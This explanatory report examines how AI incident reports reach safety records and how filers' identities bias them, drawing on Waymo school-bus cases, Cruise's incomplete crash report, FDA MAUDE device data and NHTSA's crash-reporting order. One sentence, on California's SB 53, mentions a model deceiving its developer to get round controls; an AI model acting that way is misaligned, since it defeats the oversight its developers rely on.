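# Who files AI incident reports and how the reporter's identity biases the safety record

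## How an AI failure becomes a report, and who is involved

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of events in which an AI system already in use caused harm or could have done so. Regulators of medical devices and road vehicles receive many of these accounts because the law requires companies to file them. Volunteers, researchers and international bodies gather others, mostly from the news. The safety record of a class of products is all the reports about it that regulators and researchers can consult. The person or organisation that submits a report is its filer, and the filer has often learned of the event from somebody else. How many failures reach the record, and which ones, depends on the filers and their sources as well as on the product.

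On 22 September 2025 a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a case summary from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the far side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The summary lists one news story as the only report behind the investigation, with no public complaints, manufacturer reports, crashes or injuries.

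Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Those duties apply only to crashes, as NHTSA repeated in a 2026 notice, so Waymo did not have to report this incident under the order because its car had hit nothing. Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. After talking to the company, NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be high, though it had no record of any.

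More cases surfaced in Austin, Texas, where School Transportation News reported that the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The Austin and Atlanta districts told Education Week (2026) that they had passed Waymo violations to the police, who issued citations to the company. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for software that let a car stop for a school bus and then set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covered 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA (2026) reported that most of the incidents found in the first investigation happened after the remedy date of 17 November 2025.

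That last fact shows that the failure continued after the update, but it doesn't prove that the update made the cars worse. By late November a federal regulator and at least one school district with cameras on every bus were looking for this behaviour, so a larger share of the failures would have been recorded even if the cars had not become worse.

A second Waymo case took a much shorter route. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required crash report on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened an investigation, according to the agency's summary *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The company, the regulator and the generation of driving software were the same as in Atlanta, but this event involved physical contact, which brought it under the order.

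### The people behind a report

"Reporter" can refer to several roles in these incidents. One is the person harmed or endangered, such as the child in Santa Monica or the students in Atlanta, who were unhurt. There may also be a witness, such as a bus driver or a crossing guard. The source is whoever or whatever the filer learned of the event from, which in Austin was often a camera on the bus. The filer in Santa Monica was Waymo. In Atlanta nobody filed a report with NHTSA, whose staff picked up the news story themselves. An investigator then tries to assign a cause, and somebody publishes the result.

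Regulators care whether the company that files a report also discovered the incident. In a letter to Waymo dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked how the company had first learned of each school bus incident and which internal process had caught the ones it found itself. NHTSA also requested separate totals for consumer complaints, field reports, lawsuits, legal claims, and citations from school districts and police. In a company filing, an incident that Waymo's engineers found in the logs would look the same as one that Waymo heard about from a police officer, though only the latter would suggest that the company's own monitoring had missed something.

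In medicine, the roles are divided among more people. TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its distributor, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, describes what followed. One patient, Erin Ralph, had a sinus operation in June 2022 and was found to have had a stroke only after she had left the hospital. Her lawsuit alleges that the system misdirected her surgeon, which Acclarent denies. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said the reports about TruDi "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong.

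Ralph is the person harmed, but she could not have watched the screen as the surgeon could, so his view of what it showed matters a great deal to any account of the case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not use the device reports it receives to settle causes, so a court may be the first body to rule on the software's role.

Publishing a report does not confirm it either. The FDA's public device database, described in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, carries a notice that submitting a report is not necessarily an admission that anyone caused the event. The FDA also blacks out trade secrets before release. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), gives an identifier to any report that meets its evidence rule, but does not guarantee that every claim in it is true. Its authors also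 disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that bears on which cases they collect and how they classify them.

### What counts as an event, and where reports go

An incident usually means an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In medical device reporting, an adverse event is a death, serious injury or malfunction that may be connected with a device. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so some near misses are reported as malfunctions.

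The FDA's MAUDE database holds mandatory reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals, and voluntary reports from clinicians and patients. Companies file vehicle crash reports under the Standing General Order, and vehicle owners can send complaints to NHTSA.

Two public databases cover AI of every kind. Contributors send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. Its definition of an incident includes alleged harm and near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. The OECD reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard". The Atlanta school bus case would fit the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident, but would probably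 be a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the crash order does not cover it.

Newer laws add reporting duties specifically for AI companies. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) classifies that definition as based on harm that has already occurred. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. California's definition covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

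Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) finds only less standardised equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation. Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

Under required reporting, the law obliges a named party to file once it knows of a certain kind of event. Voluntary reporting depends on someone making the effort to file. A legal duty mostly affects the decision to disclose, and it does little to produce reports of failures that nobody with the duty has noticed or understood. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing AI incident databases have had to rely on what people volunteered or had already made public.

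### Six stages

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters (detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope), and different people control each filter.

**Detection** depends on who can observe the event. In Austin, that was a school district with cameras. More often it is the company that runs the system, because it has the logs, but even with logs it can miss failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure excludes incidents that were never detected.

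**Attribution** is the judgement that an AI system caused or contributed to the event. It can be difficult even when a car has no driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The failure could be attributed to the AI, the agent, or a procedure that let the car proceed on one wrong answer. The board had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

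Researchers can also attribute incidents long after publication. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) re-screens the OECD monitor's entries for whether harm occurred and whether AI contributed, then assigns each incident to the organisations that provided or deployed the system. Database editors do not always identify deployers the same way. In one case, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited its system as deployers.

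**Recording** requires a trace of the failure to exist and survive. The operator usually controls that trace too. For example, NHTSA had to ask Waymo for video of each violation, from at least 30 seconds before it to at least 30 seconds after. Even the organisation deploying a system may lack some of the evidence, because it cannot always monitor the material users give the system.

At the **disclosure** stage, someone who holds a record decides what to pass on. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Its staff had tried to show the regulator a video that morning, but the crucial part did not play. They handed over a copy later that day, but Cruise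 did not correct the report, and another report ten days after the crash also left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A simple funnel, in which an event either passes or drops out, does not describe this case, because the crash was reported on time but without its worst part.

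**Capture** is done by database editors and contributors, and news-based databases can capture an event only after a journalist has written about it. The same event can also be reported more than once, as sometimes happens at the FDA. At the AI Incident Database, editors decide by hand whether a new report belongs to an incident already listed, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). The number of reports can therefore be higher or lower than the number of incidents.

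**Scope**, or whether an event fits the database's definition, comes last in this scheme because Mengesha and colleagues have in mind public databases, whose editors sort the reports they receive. Where the law requires reporting, however, a company checks whether an event counts as a reportable crash before it sends anything, and an event that fails the check may never become known outside the company.

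### The same product, two records

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of these filters. Two products each fail 1,000 times in a year, in the same way and with the same consequences. The example covers only the first four stages and assumes that the database accepts everything that reaches it. Each probability below is the chance that a failure passes a stage, given that it passed the one before.

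| Stage (invented figures) | First product: chance of passing | Failures left | Second product: chance of passing | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Attribution | 0.4 | 200 | 0.8 | 720 |
| Recording | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 648 |
| Disclosure | 0.8 | 80 | 0.95 | about 616 |

Multiplying the four chances gives the reporting probability, the chance that a failure of this kind ends up in the safety record. It is 8% for the first product and about 62% for the second. Anyone comparing the two records would conclude that the second product fails nearly eight times as often, although the two are equally safe. The first product's reporting probability is this low even though no single stage looks disastrous and its filers disclose four-fifths of the failures they have on record.

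Changes over time mislead in the same way. If a training course taught users of the first product to recognise its failures, and attribution rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the next year's record would hold 160 reports instead of 80, and failures would appear to have doubled.

A record can be incomplete without being biased. If every kind of failure had the same 8% chance of being reported, the record would omit most failures but, apart from chance variation, show them in the right proportions. Bias arises when the chance of a report depends on the kind of failure or on whom it happened to. Suppose a product had 1,000 near misses, each with the first column's 8% chance of being reported, and 1,000 crashes, each with the second column's 61.6% chance. The record would hold 80 near misses and 616 crashes, and a reader would conclude that crashes were almost nine-tenths of the problem when they were half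 of it. Collecting ten times as many reports in the same way would not change that proportion.

Mengesha and colleagues expect real bias of this kind and think it compounds at each stage. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking user that spreads on social media and draws a company statement is very likely to be recorded. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant has the means to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

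A raw count of reports also combines the probability of reporting with exposure (how much people use a system) and how often the system does harm per use. In the roughly three years before Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The software may have made the device more dangerous, as one of the lawsuits alleges. Surgeons may also have used it in many more operations, or become quicker to suspect it once it carried the AI label. Separating these explanations would require at least the number of operations in each period, which MAUDE does not record.

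## Who files medical device reports and whose account they carry

Knowing who filed the TruDi reports in MAUDE would also help in interpreting them. Device manufacturers, importers and hospitals have different reporting duties under US law. Patients and individual doctors have no duty to report. The federal regulation *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) sets out these duties, and FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* summarises them by type of filer.

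| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to kill or seriously injure someone if repeated | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if the event calls for urgent action to protect the public or the FDA has asked |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunctions of the same kind | Manufacturer only | 30 calendar days |
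| Hospital or other user facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer (FDA only if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
| Hospital or other user facility | Yearly summary of its death and injury reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Distributor that is not an importer | Nothing, but it must keep records of complaints | None | None |
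| Patient, doctor, nurse or anyone else | Nothing, but they may report by choice | FDA | None |

"User facilities" are hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient centres for surgery, diagnosis or treatment. The regulation leaves out doctors' offices, which include dentists' and optometrists' practices. Nobody at an optometrist's practice has to report it when software that reads eye scans misses a disease.

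Under these rules, the FDA learns much of what hospitals know through the manufacturer. When a device seriously injures a patient, the hospital normally reports to the manufacturer, which sends the FDA the detailed account. The hospital also sends the FDA a yearly summary, but the summary needs only a brief description of each event.

A hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, even if a repeat would be dangerous. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports about WAVE, a platform that lets clinicians follow patients' heart rates and alarms remotely. Users noticed that it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was seriously harmed, so a hospital in that position could lawfully have chosen not to report the failure.

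Doctors, nurses and patients can report device problems directly to the FDA through its voluntary programme, MedWatch. Few health workers seem to report them by any route. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) pooled survey results and found that about 45% of health professionals had come across a device-related adverse event, while about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied so much between surveys that these averages are only rough. The agency also runs MedSun, which FDA (2026) describes as a network of over 300 clinical facilities that report device events online. Hospitals in such a network are presumably more attentive to device problems than most.

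### From complaint to manufacturer's report

If a nurse tells a company's sales representative that a blood analyser has given an impossible reading, that remark is a complaint under the FDA's rules. A complaint can be oral and need only allege a problem with a device's quality, reliability, safety or performance. The company must keep a file of complaints and decide whether each one describes a reportable event. It has 30 days to report such an event, starting when any employee, including a sales representative, learns of it. Manufacturers sometimes miss this deadline, according to BMJ Group.

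The company may decide not to report if its information would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to a death or serious injury, and that any malfunction would be unlikely to do so if it happened again. It then keeps its reasoning in its own files, which FDA inspectors can read but the public can't.

If the company does report, it must also investigate. The current rule, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires it to ask the hospital or the person who first raised the problem for missing details, to supply whatever it can learn by testing the device, and to evaluate the cause. If the hospital has sent its own report, the company has to include the information from that report and any corrections to it. If a patient, a nurse and a surgeon all complain about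 the same event, the company may file a single report.

The FDA therefore receives a manufacturer's report, although MAUDE keeps some information about its origin. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists separate fields for the type of filer, how the manufacturer learned of the event, and the occupation of the person who first raised it. For the blood analyser, a complete record would list the filer as a manufacturer, the source as a health professional and the occupation as nurse. The company would still write the description of the event, and the regulation includes no step for the nurse to check it. The FDA also removes the names of reporters and hospitals before publication, so a researcher can't ask the nurse what she saw.

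It makes sense to give the manufacturer this job because it can examine the device and compare the event with other complaints, which a nurse can't do. Reports about Dario, a blood glucose meter used with a phone app, show the drawback. In one report quoted by Babic and colleagues, the company wrote that "the user refused to troubleshoot with Dario's representatives" and that it did not have enough information to investigate. In another, it concluded that a customer had misused the device and said he had realised "that it was his own mistake". Both statements may be accurate, but readers have only the company's account of what its customers said and did.

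In a similar hospital case in January 2019, a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a product that analyses heart scans. The patient later developed serious chest pain, a further scan showed that the result had been a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The report classified the event as an injury. The company investigated its own product and concluded that an analyst had made the error and the software had worked properly. For that reason, Babic and colleagues think "injury" is the wrong label. But the regulation counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, so the label is easier to defend than they suggest.

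The filing rules also affect how many records an event produces. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, if a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer all report the same event, the database will hold four records. If one company receives several complaints about the same event, there may be only one record. Some records summarise many events, and *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) reports that mislabelled summaries hid nearly 12,000 events.

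### Filers and sources in 7.8 million records

*Reporter's Occupation and Source of Adverse Device Event Reports* (Kavanagh, Brown and colleagues, 2019) examined 7,766,737 MAUDE records from 1997 through 2018 and found that 96.6% originated with the manufacturer. Among people who reported directly to the FDA, patients and their families and friends were the largest group, with almost five times as many reports as physicians. Nurses filed 2.77 times as many direct reports as physicians. Physicians' direct reports made up 0.09% of all records, or about 7,000, fewer than one a day nationwide.

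Physicians noticed many more problems than they reported directly to the FDA. Kavanagh and colleagues also found that only 0.49% of physicians' reports went directly to the agency. If those reports amount to 0.09% of all records, then physicians were the source of roughly 18% of all records (0.09 ÷ 0.49), or about 1.4 million. Nearly all of those reached the FDA through somebody else, usually a company. "Originated with the manufacturer" therefore describes who filed the reports and gives little indication of who first noticed the problems.

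The patients' lead over physicians shows only that patients more often write to the FDA themselves, perhaps because they have no contact at the company. A surgeon often has one, and can complain to a sales representative in the operating theatre without filling in a form.

Kavanagh and colleagues want many more physicians to report directly to the FDA, because they expect a physician's perspective to improve data quality. When the manufacturer also reports an event, the physician's report would give the FDA a second account, written by someone who was there. It would also inflate a simple count of reports, because the same event would be recorded twice.

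The 96.6% figure is also dated, since about two-thirds of the 23.6 million records in the FDA's main file at the end of 2025 are more recent than the study. Each type of filer's share of reports can change when the rules change. *Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (2025), which covers 1991 to 2022, found shifts around 2015 and 2018 that may be linked to new regulations. The FDA made electronic filing compulsory for manufacturers and importers in August 2015, and in August 2018 it began letting some manufacturers send certain reports as quarterly summaries.

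### Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals compared

The dominance of manufacturers matters partly because different kinds of filers describe events differently. *Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources* (2025) compared reports from 2005 to 2022 by type of filer. The reporting form lets filers indicate that an event involved a product problem. Manufacturers did so in 29.2% of their reports, distributors in 2.7% and user facilities in 56.7%.

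Those gaps are large enough for the mix of filers to change the overall figure substantially. If 97 of every 100 reports came from manufacturers and 3 from facilities, a mix similar to the one Kavanagh and colleagues found, about 30% would indicate a product problem (0.97 × 29.2 + 0.03 × 56.7 = 30.0). That is almost the same as the manufacturers' own 29.2%. If each group filed half, the figure would be about 43%. An analyst who saw a rise from 30% to 43% might well suspect that devices had become less reliable, even if only the mix of filers had changed.

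Filers report on different devices, so the gap between 29.2% and 56.7% can't show that manufacturers conceal product problems. Dental implants accounted for 89% of distributors' reports. When an implant fails to fuse with the jawbone, the filer may record a clinical outcome even if no one has found a defect, and clinical codes made up 85.7% of the problem codes in distributors' reports. Manufacturers' largest categories were infusion pumps (10.1%) and dental implants (7.6%). Facilities most often reported on intravenous tubing, electrosurgical tools and heart pumps.

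An invented example shows how the mix of devices alone could produce the difference between manufacturers' and facilities' reports, without anyone hiding anything. Suppose there are only two kinds of device, pumps and implants, and every filer indicates a product problem in 60% of pump reports and 2% of implant reports. If pumps account for 47% of manufacturers' reports and 94% of facilities' reports, then about 29% of manufacturers' reports and about 57% of facilities' reports will indicate a product problem. Both figures are close to the real ones.

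The legal duties probably widen the gap too. Hospitals report most serious injuries only to the manufacturer, so the hospital reports that reach the FDA should mainly cover deaths, injuries from devices whose manufacturer is unknown, and malfunctions that staff chose to report. A nurse who files a report the law doesn't require probably does so because she suspects the product.

There is also some evidence that the two sides don't simply blame each other. Problems with how someone used the device made up 30.8% of the codes in facilities' reports, while the categories listed for manufacturers leave at most about 12% for such problems. Hospitals trying to protect their own staff would be expected to report a smaller share of use problems than manufacturers, although the difference in devices could also explain this result.

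A better test would compare what a hospital and a manufacturer wrote about the same event. Deaths are a good place to start, because a hospital must report them to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and the database keeps a separate record for each filer. If manufacturers indicated product problems less often than hospitals did for the same deaths, the type of device could not explain the difference.

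### Reports about AI devices

Far fewer reports involve AI devices. Babic and colleagues searched MAUDE for reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices with AI functions and assembled a dataset of 823 devices and 943 reports. Two products account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes from patients' samples has 319, mostly about misidentified microbes, and Dario's glucose meter has 275, mostly about wrong readings.

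Babic and colleagues put the concentration much higher, stating that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, against about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. The four codes with the most reports contain 776 of the 943, or 82%, so four devices could account for at most that share. The reports are heavily concentrated by either figure.

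The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the worst. Babic and colleagues point out that their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of Dario's reports involve mistakes by users, such as testing with expired strips. A company that logs every call about such mistakes and sends it to the FDA will look worse than a competitor that doesn't.

The information needed to identify the source is also missing more often for AI devices.

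| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the first reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Occupation of the first reporter | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high. Babic and colleagues count 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information" in that field, which together make up 65% of the 943 reports. That is still well above 43%.

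Some of these gaps have causes other than carelessness. The regulation lists the location of an event among the items hospitals and importers should report, but not among those for manufacturers. Manufacturers have to pass on what a hospital's report contained, so the absence of any locations suggests that few, if any, of the 943 reports drew on a formal hospital report. The FDA's downloadable files also leave the health professional field blank for every voluntary report. Two products account for most of the reports, so the missing occupations may reflect the habits of two companies more than anything about AI. Still, researchers can't tell whether patients or laboratory staff raised the problem in nearly a third of the reports.

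Malfunctions make up 91% of the AI device reports, against 77% for other devices. Hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions, so only manufacturers could have been required to report them to the FDA. If a manufacturer fails to recognise a malfunction or decides that it isn't reportable, the FDA will learn of it only if someone reports it voluntarily.

Later counts confirm that most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 adverse events (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death) for 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched 903 devices against reports published up to August 2024 and found MAUDE reports for only 52, or 5.8%.

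The totals of 943 and 489 differ partly because the studies covered different sets of devices. The reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the naming systems for medical devices have no codes for AI, so its researchers had to screen reports by hand. Ren and colleagues searched by manufacturer and device name, which can miss reports with misspelt or outdated names.

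Ren and colleagues also checked which devices had been recalled, and found that 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE. Some may have reports filed under another name. In other cases the company may have found the fault in its own testing before anyone complained, which would be a good outcome. Whatever the reason, anyone relying on MAUDE for a warning would have had none for two-thirds of the recalled devices.

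### The 2026 move to a new database

In March 2026 FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products it regulates, and planned for it to replace MAUDE in May. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Morgan Lewis, listed device data as still due by the end of May.

MAUDE remained in use after that date. *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared on 18 August, and FDA's device data for software developers was marked as updated on 8 September. On its download page, FDA still says that MAUDE data will arrive in AEMS during 2026. For now, researchers who want a long run of reports by type of filer can use the downloadable MAUDE files, which go back to the 1990s, whereas the MAUDE search page covers only the last ten years.

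The new system may make such comparisons harder at first. Morgan Lewis warns companies that AEMS will stop supporting some country and adverse event codes they use in electronic device reports. A category may therefore shrink in 2026 only because filers had to choose a different code.

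## What a vehicle company must know before it has to report

A medical device manufacturer has 30 days to report an event, starting when any of its employees learns of it. The Standing General Order sets shorter deadlines for road vehicles, but it too requires a company to report a crash only after the company has received information about it. Some makers receive crash data from their cars almost at once, while others hear of a crash weeks later or never.

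NHTSA's older system of "early warning" reports from vehicle makers was poorly suited to automation. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports arrive quarterly, cover a death only if somebody has already claimed or alleged a defect, and don't identify which vehicles had automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance (steering and speed control that a human must constantly supervise).

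### What the order requires

The order named 106 companies in May 2026, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and makers of add-on equipment, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). Owners, drivers, passengers and independent dealers have no duty to report. Someone who crashes a private car with driver assistance on does not break the order by telling only their insurer.

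NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact on a public road that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes abruptly and the van behind it swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi is involved if somebody alleges that its braking contributed.

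The automation must also have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. A crash meets this condition if the driver switches off the steering assistance and hits a parked car 20 seconds later. It also does if the driver tried to switch the system on and it didn't engage. NHTSA justifies the 30 seconds as an allowance for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is driving. The rule also means a crash can't go unreported just because the system switched off right before impact. But some reported crashes happened after a human had been driving for nearly 30 seconds, so a report doesn't show that the automation was at fault.

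The severity of the crash determines whether the company must report it, and how quickly. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, changed several of these rules.

| Worst result of the crash | Automated driving system, such as a robotaxi | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, someone taken to hospital, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days (1 day before the amendment) | 5 days (1 day before) |
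| Airbag deployment | 5 days (unchanged) | 5 days (unchanged) |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days (unchanged) | No report (5 days before) |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly (unchanged) | No report (unchanged) |
| Less property damage | Monthly, but only if the car was the sole vehicle involved or struck something (all such crashes before) | No report (unchanged) |

Reporting deadlines are counted in calendar days from when the company receives notice of the crash. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

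NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because it forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often didn't follow up until several days later. The amendment also ended the monthly filings in which companies confirmed they had nothing to report, and most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies.

The change to tow-aways matters most for anyone studying trends. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report a Level 2 driver assistance crash in which a car is towed away but no airbag deploys, no one is hurt badly enough to go to hospital and no vulnerable road user is hit. Reports of Level 2 crashes could therefore fall even if safety doesn't change.

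The order requires companies to report until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs the White House budget office to approve the paperwork every three years. The office last approved it on 6 March 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* proposed an "extension" of a current approval. By late May the agency was requesting a "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. The May notice repeats the general rule that nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, so a company might argue that it had no duty to report during a gap.

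Most of the 14 comments on the renewal supported it. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting essential. NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and plans to turn it into a regulation.

### What counts as notice

The order defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including data from the vehicle, a customer's phone call, a lawsuit or a news story. The company needn't have verified the information or agree with it. Some commenters objected to this definition in 2026, but NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh and thinks waiting for verification would delay them. The one exception is when a company knows about a crash only from another company's report under the order and has nothing materially different to add.

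A company can know about a crash without knowing that it is reportable. Suppose an insurer writes to a carmaker that one of its cars has hit a parked lorry and that the airbags went off. The carmaker now knows about the crash and its severity, but if the letter doesn't mention driver assistance and the car has sent no data, it may not know that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that crashes go unreported when the owner doesn't say that the automation was engaged.

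Robotaxi companies rarely have this problem. They run their own fleets, their cars carry many cameras and sensors, and the automation is nearly always driving. NHTSA expects companies with automated driving systems to monitor all their crashes routinely. It also expects only 4% of their five-day reports to need updates, compared with 9% for Level 2 crashes, which is consistent with robotaxi companies knowing more from the start. They can still leave information out of their reports, as Cruise did.

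Makers of privately owned cars depend on information that reaches them from sources such as telematics (data the car sends wirelessly to its maker), complaints, police inquiries and press reports. NHTSA therefore cautions that a maker with advanced telematics may report more crashes than one without it simply because it learns of more of them, and cautions against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

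### Reports by company and source

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the best recent breakdown of Level 2 reports by company. Tesla filed 2,439 of the reports submitted from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next two companies filed 99 and 60, and nine carmakers each filed fewer than ten.

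About 74% of all reports came from telematics, and 95% of those involved Tesla's cars. Complaints and claims supplied about 12%, and the media, law enforcement, testing and field reports supplied less than 3% each. These percentages are enough to estimate how Tesla's sources differ from other companies' sources.

| Level 2 reports, July 2021 to December 2025 | Tesla | All other companies |
|---|---|---|
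| Total | 2,439 | about 430 |
| Learned of through telematics | about 2,020 (83%) | about 100 (roughly a quarter) |
| Learned of in other ways | about 415 | about 330 |

Even without the telematics reports, Tesla filed more than half of the total, as the bottom row of the table shows. Telemetry alone therefore can't explain Tesla's share, especially since the company would have learned of some of the automatically reported crashes later through complaints. Tesla owners may use driver assistance for more miles, or the system may crash more often per mile. Data collected under the order can't show which, because it doesn't include mileage, and NHTSA declined to add it in 2026.

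The NTSB nevertheless thinks other companies' crashes are underreported. It cites an industry study of nine carmakers, excluding Tesla, in which 54% of 2023 models had lane centering and 68% had adaptive cruise control, the two features that make up a Level 2 system. With that many equipped cars on the road, single-digit crash totals over four and a half years look implausibly low. But the study didn't measure how often drivers used these features.

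The NTSB's figures imply about 2,870 Level 2 reports over the whole period, but NHTSA expects 3,704 a year and said in May 2026 that this matched what it had been receiving under the amended rules. Either reporting has risen steeply since mid-2025 or the two agencies count differently. If reporting has risen, the shares above describe the early years of the order better than the present.

### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

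Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera checks that they are watching the road. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using it in San Antonio, Texas, was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E in Philadelphia was doing 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone when it hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers.

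Neither Ford vehicle braked or steered away. The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who were not paying attention and relied too much on the automation, and found that alcohol also contributed to the Philadelphia crash. Ford clearly had to report both crashes, because people had died and BlueCruise was on. At the time, the company had one day to report a fatal crash after learning of it.

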